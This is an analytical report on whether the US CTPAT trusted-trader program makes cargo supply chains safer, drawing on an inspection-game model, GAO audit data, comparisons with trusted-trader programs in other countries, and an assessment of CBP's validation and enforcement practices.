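In the airport models, trusted people were low-risk before they joined. CTPAT is also supposed to make firms safer, and in *Securing the Containerized Supply Chain*, Bakshi and Gans (2010) model how it might do so as a three-step game. First, CBP announces how often and how thoroughly it will inspect containers, how often it will audit members, and how it will punish cheating. Each importer then decides whether to join. Finally, terrorists who can carry out only one attack choose the container that gives them the best chance of success.

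Since terrorists target the most vulnerable container, CBP does best by leaving the safest containers uninspected and inspecting the others more often as their risk scores rise, until terrorists have no reason to prefer one of those over another. A uniform rate would waste inspections on containers that terrorists would never pick. Members face fewer inspections only because their containers have lower risk scores, so a member's container with a high score is as likely to be inspected as any other container with that score.

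Importers compare the cost of better security with the delays they would avoid, and those with low costs join the program. CBP can then inspect the remaining risky containers more thoroughly without holding up trade any longer than before. When inspection capacity is fixed and too small to remove the threat entirely, the program lowers the expected loss from an attack and leaves importers no worse off.

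That is the strongest theoretical support for CTPAT, but it assumes that membership makes containers safer and that CBP's risk scores are accurate. Bakshi and Gans acknowledge that the program's effectiveness depends critically on both conditions and that their model takes them as given, so it leaves open whether either is true.

In the model, CBP may also gain from inspecting some risky containers more than security requires, because longer delays push more firms to join. In a version with stronger assumptions about how membership lowers risk, giving CBP more inspectors makes the border safer but reduces membership, since CBP has less need of importers' help. Growth in membership is therefore a poor measure of a program's success.

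The model also gives a rule for how often to audit. A firm that joins and then skips the security work saves money and still gets lighter inspection. Without audits, therefore, no firm for which compliance costs anything would comply. The firm most tempted to cheat is the one that only just decided to join, because its compliance cost is almost as large as its benefit from membership. If an audit catches it, it loses that benefit and pays a penalty as well. When the penalty can be up to *k* times the benefit, the audits needed to keep that firm honest are:

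share of members audited each year = 1 / (1 + *k*)

If the penalty equals the benefit, *k* is 1 and CBP has to audit half of its members every year. At the time, CBP planned to recheck each member every three years. The law now requires CBP to validate each member at least once every four years, or about a quarter of members a year. By this formula, that would be enough only if the penalty were three times the benefit.

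The formula is a rough guide. It ignores other reasons to stay in the program, such as keeping customers who insist on membership, and Bakshi and Gans say this may have made their audit rate too high. It also covers only one year, while an expelled firm may lose several years of benefits. But the model assumes that an audit always detects cheating, and a visit that CBP arranges in advance may not. If audits caught only half of the cheats, CBP would need twice as many audits for the same penalty, and at *k* = 1 it would have to audit every member every year.

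## Whether certified firms are involved in fewer violations

GAO's January 2026 audit found that CTPAT members were involved in only about 1 percent of the security incidents that US officials recorded in the cargo supply chain over five years. Members account for more than half of US imports by value. The comparison is limited evidence that certified firms are safer, because most of the incidents involved courier parcels and CBP counted members' incidents differently from everyone else's.

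### What GAO counted

GAO found about 215,000 security incidents for fiscal 2020 to 2024 in SEACATS, the database in which CBP records the property it seizes. CBP defines a security incident broadly, as illegal or harmful cargo or people entering the supply chain. Counterfeit goods made up 39 percent of the violations in these incidents and drugs 27 percent. Another category, prohibited items, includes fireworks and Cuban cigars.

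The figure for members comes from a separate spreadsheet. Each day, CTPAT staff at headquarters search the previous 24 hours of SEACATS records for incidents involving members and type what they find into the spreadsheet. GAO used it to estimate that 480 members were involved in about 2,200 incidents.

Those 480 firms equal about 4 percent of CTPAT's membership. The 480 covers five years of incidents, but the membership count is from August 2025, so a firm that had an incident in 2020 and later left the program is included only in the 480. The audit has no matching percentage for non-members, so readers can't tell from it whether 4 percent is low.

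Of the 480 firms, 320 had one incident each. The other 160 had more than one and were involved in at least 1,880 of the 2,200 incidents, or about 85 percent. GAO's counts for a single air carrier add up to 117 incidents between September 2021 and September 2024. A large airline carries so much cargo that it would be involved in many incidents even with good security, so a high count doesn't prove that a firm is careless.

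### Setting courier parcels aside

Express consignment carriers, the courier companies that deliver parcels door to door, were involved in 173,972 incidents, or 81 percent of the total. Without them, about 41,000 incidents remain. If none of the members' incidents involved couriers, members accounted for about 5 percent of the remaining incidents, five times their share of all incidents.

Some of the members' incidents may have involved couriers, which would make the share lower. The audit's breakdown of members has no courier category, but a courier company could belong to CTPAT as an air carrier or a customs broker. Courier companies do join trusted-trader programs; in a May 2025 speech, Julian Hill MP named DHL as a member of Australia's.

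The parcels belong in the count if the question is how contraband enters the country, since fentanyl is as dangerous in a parcel as in a crate. But they are little help in judging whether our furniture importer is safer than a similar importer outside CTPAT, which requires comparing similar businesses.

### Comparing carriers with carriers

The closest available comparison is between the log entries for member carriers and all incidents in the same mode of transport. The percentages below were calculated for this report by dividing the figures in one GAO table by those in another, and the two tables use different counting methods.

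| Mode | All incidents, fiscal 2020–2024 | Entries for member carriers | Ratio, all five years | Ratio, fiscal 2023 | Ratio, fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air | 21,636 | 888 | 4% | 3% | 5% |
| Sea | 10,696 | 654 | 6% | 2% | 18% |
| Road (commercial trucks) | 4,475 | 306 | 7% | 5% | 11% |
| Rail | 323 | 208 | 64% | 56% | 69% |

The rail figures are an example of how hard the two tables are to reconcile. In fiscal 2020, the log has 62 entries for member railroads, but SEACATS has only 52 train incidents of any kind, so the first number can't be part of the second.

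A likely reason is that SEACATS covers only incidents in which CBP seized something. The members' log also has 112 entries for people who entered the country without inspection, and one of the audit's examples is a railroad that carried two people across the southwest border illegally. If all 112 entries involved trains and none led to a seizure, 96 rail entries would remain, and the ratio would fall from 64 to about 30 percent.

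Even perfectly matched counts would not show whether members have a lower incident rate, because the audit does not report what share of shipments they carry in each mode. If member railroads carried 90 percent of rail shipments, their 64 percent of incidents would mean an incident rate only about a fifth of that for other railroads. If member shipping lines carried just 3 percent of sea cargo, their 6 percent of incidents would mean about twice the rate of other lines. The 90 and 3 percent figures are invented, but they show that members' share of incidents can be high when their incident rate is low, and vice versa.

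Members' share of violations is informative only when compared with their share of cargo, which is the same comparison as between *x* and *s* in the break-even condition. Their 51 percent share of imports by value is a poor substitute for their share of cargo, because one container of phones can be worth as much as many containers of furniture. That figure also covers the whole program, and members' share of air cargo may be very different from their share of trucking.

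### What the log leaves out

Counterfeits are the largest category of violation in the total, but CTPAT staff recorded very few of them for most of the period. SEACATS has about 76,500 counterfeit violations from fiscal 2020 to 2023. The members' log has two entries for intellectual property violations in those four years and 374 in fiscal 2024.

Members' recorded incidents rose fourfold between fiscal 2023 and 2024. CBP officials told GAO that this was because the program had begun around that time to record small trademark violations and seizures of the chemicals used to make fentanyl, and members almost certainly did not suddenly start shipping counterfeits.

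The change was greatest at sea, where entries for member shipping lines rose from 37 to 417 while all sea incidents rose only from 2,170 to 2,351. Shipping lines' security is unlikely to have worsened that much in one year, so the early figures were probably far too low. That makes fiscal 2024 the best single year to use. Members had roughly 1,040 incidents that year, about 2 percent of all incidents and 9 percent of those that did not involve couriers.

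Drug cases are more encouraging. Drug entries in the members' log fell from 355 in fiscal 2021 to 99 in fiscal 2024, while drug violations in SEACATS rose from 11,778 to 17,585. Part of the fall may be due to classification, since SEACATS counts medicines as drugs and the members' log lists them separately. With medicines included, members' entries still fell from 358 to 229, and their share of all drug violations fell from about 3 percent to 1.3 percent.

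That is the best sign in the data that members' record is improving, but two things unrelated to their security could explain it. First, the growth in the total may have come mostly from courier parcels. The audit doesn't split drug cases by mode of transport, so this can't be checked. Second, some of the newly recorded fentanyl chemicals may have been logged as "other", a category that grew from 16 entries to 371 in fiscal 2024. The audit doesn't specify which category they went into.

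Headquarters staff also leave out incidents that CTPAT's field offices discover or that members report themselves. Field staff record these as notes in a different computer system. CTPAT's acting director said that, to his knowledge, members don't often report incidents, but no official could give GAO a number.

Other flaws make the count too high. Staff create a separate entry for each member connected to an incident. Auditors found four entries with the same date, place, drug and quantity, each for a different member, and CBP officials acknowledged that such entries could all describe one incident.

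The log is also a poor guide to how serious the incidents were. In 39 percent of its records, staff did not describe what CBP had seized, so a reader might not be able to tell a box of fake handbags from a container full of cocaine. GAO judged the data good enough for approximate numbers, which seems fair for the estimate of 2,200 incidents. Comparing the log with SEACATS is much less reliable because staff compiled the two under different rules.

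### Involvement without fault

Suppose officers find drugs in our furniture importer's container. If the importer, its customs broker, the trucking company and the shipping line are all CTPAT members, CTPAT staff could log all four. According to CBP officials, staff may do this at the start of an investigation, before they have worked out who was responsible.

Customs brokers were the largest group in the log, with 153 of the 480 firms, though brokers mainly submit information and payments to CBP for their clients. Air and sea carriers make up less than 1 percent of members but about 60 percent of the log's entries. Carriers move cargo for many customers, including firms that have never applied to CTPAT, so their incidents partly reflect how careful those customers are.

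A criminal could also use a firm's name without its knowledge, or a member might tip off officers about contraband in its own cargo. If an agency counted the resulting seizure against that member, it would penalize the member for cooperating.

Some incidents should still count even though the member did nothing illegal. CTPAT asks firms to control their seals and screen their staff so that criminals can't use the firms to smuggle. If a smuggler bribes a member's driver, the company may be a victim, but its security has still failed. How often customs should inspect members depends on whether contraband travels in their cargo, whoever put it there.

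Importers offer a fairer test than carriers or brokers, since they choose their suppliers and their shipments get the lower risk scores. They make up 30 percent of CTPAT's members, or about 3,300 firms. Only 49 of them appear in the log, and they account for 61 entries over five years.

That is a small number for firms that bring in so much cargo, but the audit doesn't report how many incidents involved importers outside the program, so there is nothing to compare it with. The audit breaks down the total by mode of transport instead. Comparing seizures per thousand shipments for member and non-member importers would be a better test than any of the ratios above.

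### Violations that nobody finds

Every figure so far counts only violations that officials discovered. This favors members, because the programs direct inspections away from their cargo, which makes officials less likely to find contraband in it. Julian Hill MP said one purpose of the Australian program is to let border officers focus greater scrutiny on traders outside it.

Suppose members and non-members each ship 100,000 containers a year. Officers examine 1,000 of the members' containers and 4,000 of the non-members', and make 20 seizures in each group. Both groups have the same number of seizures per shipment, so an agency might conclude that they are equally safe.

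Officers found contraband in 2 percent of the members' containers they inspected and 0.5 percent of the others. But if they chose those containers at random, these rates imply about 2,000 violations among members and 500 among non-members, even though officers found the same number in each group.

This correction should normally be at most four, because officers usually pick containers that look suspicious and so may find a larger share of members' violations than the low examination rate suggests. At the extreme, if officers knew exactly which containers held contraband, the 20 seizures in each group would be all there was to find, and the groups really would be equal.

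A fourfold difference in examinations is realistic. The Canada Border Services Agency's *2024–25 Departmental Results Report* (2025) shows that officers examined conventional traders 3.7 times as often as trusted ones in fiscal 2022–23, 4.3 times as often the next year and 3.1 times as often in 2024–25. The agency aims to keep the ratio at 3.5 to 1 or higher.

To correct the US data, the next table multiplies members' incidents by four and leaves everyone else's unchanged. The correction assumes that none of the members' incidents involved couriers.

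| Incidents included | Members' share of recorded incidents | Members' share after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| All, fiscal 2020–2024 | 1% | 4% |
| Without couriers, fiscal 2020–2024 | 5% | 18% |
| Without couriers, fiscal 2024 only | 9% | 28% |

Even the bottom right figure is well below members' 51 percent share of imports by value. On these assumptions, members would be safer than other firms if they handled more than about 28 percent of non-courier shipments. So members do seem to be involved in fewer violations, though the difference is much smaller than the headline suggests.

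The correction is probably too large for carriers. A member shipping line also carries containers for importers outside the program, and CBP has no reason to examine those less often. Some seizures also result from tips and intelligence, which may be just as likely to expose a member as a nonmember. But an unknown number of reports from field offices are missing, which would make members' violation rate look too low.

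Members' share of shipments is also unknown. If it were close to 50 percent, the 28 percent figure would mean that members commit violations about 40 percent as often as other firms. If it were 35 percent, they would do so about 70 percent as often. Given this uncertainty, CBP could defend inspecting members somewhat less, but it could not use the incident data to decide how much less.

The incidents are mostly counterfeits, drugs and other ordinary contraband, so they are even weaker evidence about terrorism.

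### Figures from other countries

Canada publishes something close to a violation rate for members. The Canada Border Services Agency reports that 99.98 percent of active members complied with program requirements and border law in 2024–25, just above its target of 99.9 percent. If the 99.98 percent figure covered only companies, one in 5,000 would have broken the rules.

However, the agency reports this figure for its trusted traveler and trusted trader programs combined. Individual travelers probably far outnumber companies, so the figure could stay above 99.9 percent even if many companies broke the rules. No comparable figure exists for non-members. Officers also examine trusted traders' goods less often than other traders' goods, so they miss a larger share of trusted traders' violations.

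The same Canadian publication includes results from random commercial examinations, which avoid this last problem. In 2024–25, 0.14 percent of these examinations, or about one in 700, produced a result. The agency does not split this figure by membership, but doing so would allow a much fairer comparison than the American one.

The European Court of Auditors stated that AEOs commit markedly fewer infringements than other traders, but it gave no figure. Some of that difference is probably a selection effect, because a firm needs a clean customs and tax record to join.

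Unequal inspection may matter less in the EU than in Canada. According to Agence Europe's *Court of Auditors says that common transit system is not correctly applied*, only 60 percent of the AEOs the auditors surveyed had noticed a reduction in customs controls. For the other 40 percent, the chance of being caught may have changed very little. A fair comparison would have to account for how much inspection is reduced for each firm, which could vary by country.

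Australia comes closest to having the right data. Each year its border agency audits a sample of lines from import declarations, designed to represent all such imports. The Australian Border Force's *Goods Compliance Update December 2025* (2025) reports errors in 2,061 of the 6,434 lines checked in fiscal 2024–25, or 32 percent.

Most of these were paperwork mistakes, such as the wrong tariff code, invoice terms or delivery address. The agency runs the sample mainly to estimate lost revenue, which it put at under 5 percent. A smuggler could fill in the forms correctly, so a low error rate would be better evidence of good administration than of good security.

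The published results do not separate members of the Australian Trusted Trader program from other importers. The sample is large enough that, if a quarter of the lines belonged to members, even a gap of about three percentage points between the two groups' error rates would be hard to explain by chance.

The Australian Border Force already compares how quickly cargo clears for members and non-members. According to its *Australian Trusted Trader*, members' air cargo clears in about half the time of other air cargo, and their sea cargo clears more than 25 percent faster. If the agency can match members to their shipments to measure delays, it could probably compare their error rates in the same way.

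## Whether membership makes firms more secure

If Australia's border agency found that trusted traders had lower error rates than other traders, membership might not be the reason, because admission rules favor firms that were already careful. To measure the effect of membership, researchers have to estimate how secure members would have been without it.

### Four ways to separate selection from treatment

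The simplest approach is to compare the same firms before and after they join, which removes any lasting difference between firms, such as honest owners or low-risk products. But this is unreliable if firms join after a bad year. An importer that has had an unusual run of break-ins may apply to CTPAT in response, but its next year would probably have been better even if it hadn't joined. The comparison can also hide a real effect, because an importer has to document its seal procedures and staff checks to get in, so some of the improvement may come before it joins.

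Counting seizures would also mislead, because officers open a firm's containers less often once it joins. If the examination rate fell from 4 to 1 percent, recorded violations could drop by about three-quarters with no change in security. Researchers therefore need an outcome that doesn't depend on how often officers examine containers, such as the violation rate in a random baseline sample.

If firms join at different dates, researchers can also account for changes that affect all firms. Suppose one group joins in 2022 and another in 2025. Between 2021 and 2024, the first group's violation rate falls from 1.3 to 1 percent, and the second group's falls from 1.3 to 1.2 percent. The estimated effect of membership would be the difference between the two declines, or 0.2 percentage points. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have followed the same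 trend if neither had joined. That assumption fails if the firms that join first were already planning to overhaul their security. The estimate would also be too high if violations shifted from the first group to the second.

The method works best when someone other than the firm decides when it joins. *Essays on Safety and Security Issues in Shipping and Transport Logistics* (Tong, 2018) reports that buyers increasingly require their carriers and suppliers to have CTPAT certification. A trucking company that joins because its largest customer suddenly insists on it probably didn't time the move to fit its own security plans.

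Researchers could also use the threshold for a higher tier. If CBP scored every member's security and gave Tier 3 status to those with at least 80 points, they could compare firms that scored 79 with firms that scored 80. This assumes the two groups are otherwise alike, which might not be true if some firms work just hard enough to pass or if specialists round up the scores of firms they favor. Because firms on either side of the line would have nearly the same security practices, the comparison would mostly show the effects of the extra benefits, such as whether lighter inspection makes firms careless or attracts smugglers. It wouldn't show whether preparing for membership makes firms more secure, and it would apply only to firms near the line.

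The most convincing design is a lottery, in which CBP would choose at random among qualified firms if more applied than it could admit. With enough firms, the winners and losers would be alike on average, even in ways nobody had measured. Researchers would still have to assume that the losers stay out and that officers measure violations the same way for both groups. Losers that had already built fences to apply would presumably keep them, so the lottery would miss that part of the program's effect. Researchers would also learn nothing about firms that never apply.

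Even a lottery would need a large sample to show whether membership reduces violations. If membership cut the violation rate from 1.2 to 1 percent, officers would have to open about 43,000 containers at random in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 percent significance level. If membership halved the rate to 0.6 percent, they would have to open about 3,900 in each group. Violations are probably concentrated in a few firms, which would raise both numbers.

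### What firms report about their own security

Most of the firm-level evidence comes from asking companies about themselves. In *Innovators in Supply Chain Security*, Peleg-Gillai, Bhat and Sept (2006) asked 11 manufacturers and 3 logistics companies what they had gained from investing in security. The researchers were at Stanford University, and IBM funded the study. They worked with the research arm of the National Association of Manufacturers to recruit companies known as innovators in security. They don't report how many they approached, so the response rate is unknown. Each company filled in a questionnaire listing possible benefits and then discussed its answers by phone.

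The headline 38 percent reduction in theft and loss is an average over only the companies that could quantify it. Three of the 11 manufacturers reported very few benefits, and the published percentages cover the other eight. Six of those eight reported less theft. Even if all six gave a figure, the average reduction across all 11 would be only about 21 percent, assuming the other five had none. Four of the eight reported less tampering, with an average reduction of 37 percent among those that gave figures.

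A selection effect seems to explain why the three manufacturers saw few benefits. One had had strong security for at least ten years, and it mainly gained fewer and less intrusive inspections from CTPAT. The other two had already fixed most of the problems in their processes. One of them expected membership to make its staff more alert and so better at reporting security incidents. If it was right, its recorded incidents could have risen even as its security improved.

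Some of the other companies clearly did change their practices. One that had lost valuable goods to hijackers began tracking its trucks and containers, fitted better locks and seals, checked drivers' backgrounds and sent drivers out in teams. According to the company, theft stopped completely. The measures probably explain much of the improvement, although a company can expect some improvement after a series of hijackings even if it changes nothing.

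CTPAT may deserve less of the credit for reduced theft. Peleg-Gillai and colleagues asked about security investments of every kind, and many of the companies had been making them for years. One had installed a tracking system to reduce its inventories and improve deliveries, and only later realized that the system had also made its goods more secure. The study is therefore better evidence that security measures reduce theft than that membership makes companies adopt them.

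A Department of Transportation project on US cargo terminals also concluded that better security techniques reduce losses from theft. It found the most effective single deterrent was good management and security awareness by the terminal manager. This is a problem for certification programs, because a visiting specialist can check a fence much more easily than a manager's attitude.

Theft is also a different problem from smuggling. A company notices when its goods are stolen and loses money, so it has good reason to protect them even without a program. But it may never find out that someone hid drugs in its container and removed them before delivery. Even a reliable estimate of a program's effect on theft would therefore be only indirect evidence of its effect on smuggling.

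The Business Alliance for Secure Commerce (BASC) is more relevant to this question because it began in Latin America in 1996 to fight drug smuggling. *Voluntary Supply Chain Security Program Impacts* (Gutierrez, Hintsa and colleagues, 2007) surveyed 102 of its member companies about which security measures they used, how effective the measures were for their cost, and what benefits had followed. The sample is much larger than Stanford's, but the companies were again judging their own efforts, and the survey included no non-members for comparison. It may be a good guide to which measures companies find useful, but it can't show that BASC reduced smuggling.

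Studies of CTPAT members have similar limits. *A voluntary logistics security program and international supply chain partnership* (Sheu, Lee and Niehoff, 2006) examined only five companies and focused mainly on how certification affected cooperation between trading partners. Peterson and Treat cite a 2007 University of Virginia study that found members had not yet fully realized the program's benefits, including better supply chain security.

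Managers' impressions may also depend on things other than how secure their firms are. Iowa State University's *Effectiveness of supply chain security studied by College of Business professors* describes a study of managers from 69 companies, in which a clear strategy mattered far more than resources or management support to how effective managers thought their security was. A clear strategy may well make a company safer, but it may also just make managers more confident.

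*Assessment of Customs-Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT) Program* (Gina, Farrelly and colleagues, 2021) reports the 2020 survey of CTPAT members in full. The researchers did the work for a research center of the Department of Homeland Security, CBP's parent department. They found that newer members were more likely than older ones to measure the program's benefits, so many long-standing members may have no good record of how secure they were before they joined.

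Tong shows that CTPAT can be studied with a better design. The study uses difference-in-differences to compare 101 importers that gained certification between 2006 and 2014 with 77 uncertified importers matched by industry, sales and number of employees. But Tong measured return on assets and sales growth, so the results can't show whether certified firms became more secure.

Tong had no public list of CTPAT members, so the study relied on membership announcements in news reports, company websites and annual reports. A firm that joined without announcing it could have been counted as a non-member, which would hide some of any effect. CBP knows which firms joined and when, so it could combine those dates with the results of random examinations to make the same comparison for security. GAO's incident counts can't substitute for this because they don't cover the same firms before they joined.

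### Lessons from chemical plants and workplaces

Pollution research shows how much a comparison group can matter. In October 1989, the US chemical industry's main trade association created Responsible Care, after events such as the deadly accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had damaged the whole industry's reputation. The association's roughly 180 member firms had to adopt codes containing more than 100 management practices. Like many of CTPAT's criteria, the codes required practices without setting the results firms had to achieve. For example, a firm could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices.

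*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used the program to test whether an industry can regulate itself without penalties. Members assessed their own progress every year, no outsider had to verify it, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short. Membership might still have improved firms if managers embarrassed those who lagged behind, came to share higher standards, or learned better methods from one another. But firms might also have joined without doing the work the program called for.

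King and Lenox also point out that poor performers may join to hide their poor performance. Economists call this adverse selection, the opposite of the selection effect that makes trusted traders look safe. It could happen in customs too, if smugglers join to get lighter inspection. A study that ignored selection could then make a program look worse than it is.

In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox described the results of research that covered 1,500 chemical companies and took account of their plant size and products. Members of Responsible Care had improved their pollution control, but significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole. A researcher who looked only at members, before and after they joined, would have seen the improvement and might have credited the program. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain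 without explicit sanctions.

Firms chose whether to join Responsible Care, so members' slow progress may reflect differences between firms that the research didn't account for, rather than an effect of the program. Responsible Care is also more like CTPAT in its early years, when CBP had visited few CTPAT members, than CTPAT now. The result is a good reason to doubt that membership alone changes firms, but it doesn't show how a program with real checks would perform.

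Random assignment gives stronger evidence about whether checks work. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) found that workplace safety inspections, which officials had assigned at random, reduced injuries. Employers hadn't volunteered, so the result can't be explained by careful firms choosing to take part. Injuries are also easier to count than smuggled goods, because the victim usually knows about them.

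This finding makes it more plausible that a customs validation visit improves a member's security. But membership also brings fewer examinations at the border, and if inspections keep firms careful, members might become less careful. The comparison is loose, because a safety inspector examines the workplace, while a customs officer who opens a container sees only the cargo.

CBP could test the effect of validation visits. By law, it is supposed to assess new members within a year of certification, if practicable, so it could choose at random which to visit early in the year and which to visit late. Officers would open random samples of both groups' cargo after the early visits and before the late ones. This would measure the effect of the visit, not of joining the program. Unless many firms joined that year, the test could detect only a large effect.

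## Whether agencies verify members and act on failures

A validation visit gives a member a reason to keep its promises only if the visit takes place and a bad result has consequences for the member. GAO has audited CTPAT on these points several times. In 2005, most members had never had a visit. By 2008 most had, and GAO instead questioned what the visits covered. The 2026 audit is largely about what CBP did after officers found contraband in members' cargo. CBP seldom conducted a full investigation in these cases.

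### The first visits

By November 2004, three years into the program, CBP had validated 409 of about 4,200 certified members. Only 147 of the 409 were importers. CBP had hired 40 specialists and dropped its original goal of validating every member within three years of certification, without setting a new one.

Until it visited a firm, CBP relied on paperwork and customs records. It delayed about 20 percent of applications because of problems in the firms' descriptions of their security, but said it would help fix such problems rather than reject the firm. A firm that convincingly described security measures it didn't have could therefore expect to pass this stage.

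When a specialist did visit, the specialist proposed an agenda and then agreed with the firm on which practices to review and which sites to see. Visits covered only a few of the practices a firm had described, and CBP had no written standard for how much checking was enough. According to one validation report GAO read, the validation team reviewed a major retailer's facilities in Central America, although the retailer imported the vast majority of its goods from Asia.

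Some negotiation is hard to avoid, because CBP has no authority over factories in other countries. But negotiating gives a dishonest firm a chance to steer the specialist toward its best warehouse. The auditors saw only 14 companies' files, all picked by CBP, so it is unclear how often visits went wrong. The more recent validation reports gave fuller reasons for checking particular security practices.

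### What a visit could establish

By the end of 2007, CBP had validated 79 percent of its 7,948 certified members, and it had almost four times as many specialists as in 2005. Importers now had to pass validation to get the larger benefits. Other kinds of firms, which made up 52 percent of members, still got all available benefits as soon as CBP approved their paperwork. CBP said it had no further benefits to withhold from them until validation, because carriers and brokers gained mainly from being able to market themselves as members.

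An on-site validation lasted between 4 and 12 hours. Specialists used a new electronic questionnaire of about 250 to more than 900 lines, depending on the version, in which every answer defaulted to "no." For our furniture importer, a "no" beside a question about container seals could mean that the company didn't control its seals, that the question didn't apply, or that the specialist had skipped it. Unless the specialist added a note, nobody could tell which, so CBP could not reliably analyze the answers.

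Specialists didn't test whether security measures worked, a larger problem that a better questionnaire would not have solved. A test might involve sending a stranger without a badge to walk into the importer's yard. CBP considered direct testing impractical because the program is voluntary and much of the supply chain lies outside its jurisdiction. Instead, specialists asked questions, read policies and looked around. GAO suggested that they also use the results of members' own security audits, but none of the 11 specialists it interviewed was doing so. Using those results would cost little, though a firm that pays for its own audit has some influence over what the auditor reports.

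A firm could also move up a tier with problems outstanding. Of three validation reports that CBP supplied as typical examples, two came with letters telling the company that it qualified for Tier 2 or Tier 3 benefits and listing security improvements it had to make. CBP didn't require specialists to confirm that a firm had made such improvements, or to return to the problem site at the next validation. Skipping these checks is much more reasonable when the problem is a missing document than when it is a missing fence. A senior CBP official agreed that the agency could do more to follow up, but said specialists considered how serious a shortfall was.

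CBP nevertheless reported that 97 percent of members complied with its security guidelines in fiscal 2005 and 98 percent in 2006 and 2007. The rate it published in 2024 was also 98 percent, although CBP had greatly changed how it checked members. A high rate is hard to interpret because lax checks also produce one. Suppose that 10 of every 100 firms claim security practices they don't have, and that honest firms always pass.

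| Type of check | Firms that pass | Firms with false claims among them | Reported compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 100 | 10 | 100% |
| Catches half of false claims | 95 | 5 | 95% |
| Catches nine in ten | 91 | 1 | 91% |

The applicants are equally honest in all three rows, yet the weakest check reports the best compliance.

The example also shows the limits of what a review of CBP's checks can prove. Even in the top row, 90 of the 100 firms have the security they claim. By examining CBP's procedures, auditors can establish that the agency doesn't know which members are making false claims, or how many there are, but someone would have to inspect the members to learn whether there are many.

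### Lost dates and completed visits

Auditors can also mistake bad records for missing work. In August 2015, CBP moved to a new version of the system that holds members' files. When a member moved from one specialist to another, the system sometimes changed the member's certification date, so specialists could no longer rely on the system to show who was due for review. Each specialist had to check the files of roughly 80 to 100 members by hand. Some members couldn't open their validation reports, so CBP had to give them more than the usual 90 days to say how they would fix any problems.

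GAO confirmed that the six field offices tracked completed validations in records separate from the computer system. An auditor who saw only the computer system might have concluded that CBP had lost track of its visits. GAO's main complaint was that each office kept its records differently. It recommended standard guidance, which CBP later provided.

The schedule was tight, however. To revalidate 11,490 members every four years, each of the program's 146 specialists and supervisors would have needed to complete about 20 validations a year. In its 2007 staffing plan, CBP had assumed that one specialist could complete about that many, so revalidations alone would have left no time for new members' first validations.

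Virtual visits can stretch that capacity, but they can also weaken the check. CBP's work plan for fiscal 2025 provides for both virtual and in-person visits. A specialist on a video call can read documents and interview managers, but sees only the parts of the warehouse that the firm chooses to show.

CBP can also accept a foreign customs agency's validation of a member's overseas partners in place of its own, if the two agencies have a mutual recognition arrangement. It had 11 such arrangements at the end of fiscal 2016 and 19 by July 2025, including one with the EU. A foreign agency may know local firms better than visiting CBP staff do, but CBP then depends on how carefully that agency checks them.

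### After an incident

When officers find contraband in a member's cargo, CBP's guidance calls for a post-incident analysis to determine which firms were at fault and whether to suspend or remove them. In October 2007, CBP began tracking whether staff finished these analyses within 30 days, with a target of 100 percent. For fiscal 2020 to 2024, GAO found 35 analyses for about 2,200 incidents involving members, a rate of less than 2 percent.

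The incidents involved 480 members, so if each of the 35 analyses covered a different firm, CBP fully investigated only about 7 percent of them. That is not necessarily too few, because many incidents are minor, several log entries may describe the same one, and fully investigating every box of counterfeit handbags would waste staff time. The auditors recommended that CBP choose its methods according to risk, but CBP had no written criteria for deciding which cases deserved an analysis.

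According to CBP's records, it suspended or removed 166 of the 480, or 35 percent. Membership can therefore be lost, unlike in the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, which had never expelled a firm for falling short. The exact share is doubtful, because the auditors judged CBP's enforcement records too unreliable for their purposes:

- 99 of the 166 records had at least one missing entry.
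- 59 gave neither the type of incident nor its location. In 24 of these, staff had noted that they removed the firm because of a security incident, without recording what kind.
- In seven instances, there was no record where there should have been one.
- In 30 instances, the same suspension seemed to appear more than once.

If each of those 30 instances was one surplus record, the number of firms would be nearer 136, or 28 percent of those involved.

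Even an accurate percentage would not show whether CBP was too lenient, because some of the 480 were probably blameless, such as a customs broker whose client hid drugs in a shipment. Unless the 35 analyses covered several firms each, CBP suspended or removed most of the 166 without an analysis. It may have punished some blameless firms and spared some that were at fault.

In 2005, CBP officials described to GAO a stricter rule under which a member involved in a seizure should lose its benefits and go to the top of the list for validation.

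For the 2026 audit, GAO also read the files of five randomly selected members that had been involved in incidents. CBP staff had recorded that they would not investigate eight incidents, without saying why. One was a September 2021 seizure of prescription medicine involving an air carrier, which kept its membership at the time.

| Period | Further incidents | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 until suspension in October 2023 | 37 | about 1.5 |
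| Suspension, October 2023 to April 2024 | 3 | about 0.5 |
| Reinstatement in April 2024 to the end of September 2024 | 76 | about 14 |

One of the 76 incidents happened on the day CBP reinstated the carrier. The available data show no further action against the carrier in that fiscal year.

The jump in the last row probably overstates any decline in the carrier's security. CBP had begun to log more kinds of incidents around that time, and entries for all member air carriers rose from 99 in fiscal 2023 to 428 in fiscal 2024. Still, CBP should have documented a decision after 76 incidents in under six months, even if it decided only that the carrier had done nothing wrong. The sample of five files shows what CBP's process allowed, but it is too small to show how CBP usually treats members.

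A second suspension might not have much changed how often officers opened the carrier's cargo, because the lower risk scores go mainly to importers. Our furniture importer would have more to lose. But the chance of being punished is what matters to any firm tempted to cheat. In Bakshi and Gans's model, CBP would weaken its threat as much by letting off half of the cheats it caught as by failing to catch that half.

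### What CBP said in its defense

CBP officials said that staff do a post-incident analysis only when the program's leaders ask for one, after getting more information from the member. They called the written guidance outdated and said they had started discussing a new version in April 2025. They also said that staff try to fix problems with a member before suspending it, and decide each case on all the available information.

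A good argument for some leniency is that firms would have less reason to report problems if they expected to lose their status each time they did. But CBP could be lenient and still record its reasons. Without that record, its managers can't tell whether similar firms get similar treatment, or why a firm with repeated incidents is still in the program.

The criteria that specialists check members against have also gone long periods without revision. CBP officials told GAO that a 2020 update was the first since the program began in 2001. But GAO reported in 2008 that CBP had issued new minimum criteria for nine types of members between March 2005 and November 2007. The officials may have counted those as the original criteria, because they replaced looser guidelines.

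Even on that reading, the criteria for importers went about 15 years without an update, although a 2006 law requires CBP to review them every year. Officials said they had reviewed the criteria for some types of members since 2020, but they had no documents to show it, and CBP had no formal process for these reviews. A firm may therefore pass a flawless validation and still be open to a smuggling method that nobody had thought of when CBP wrote the criteria.

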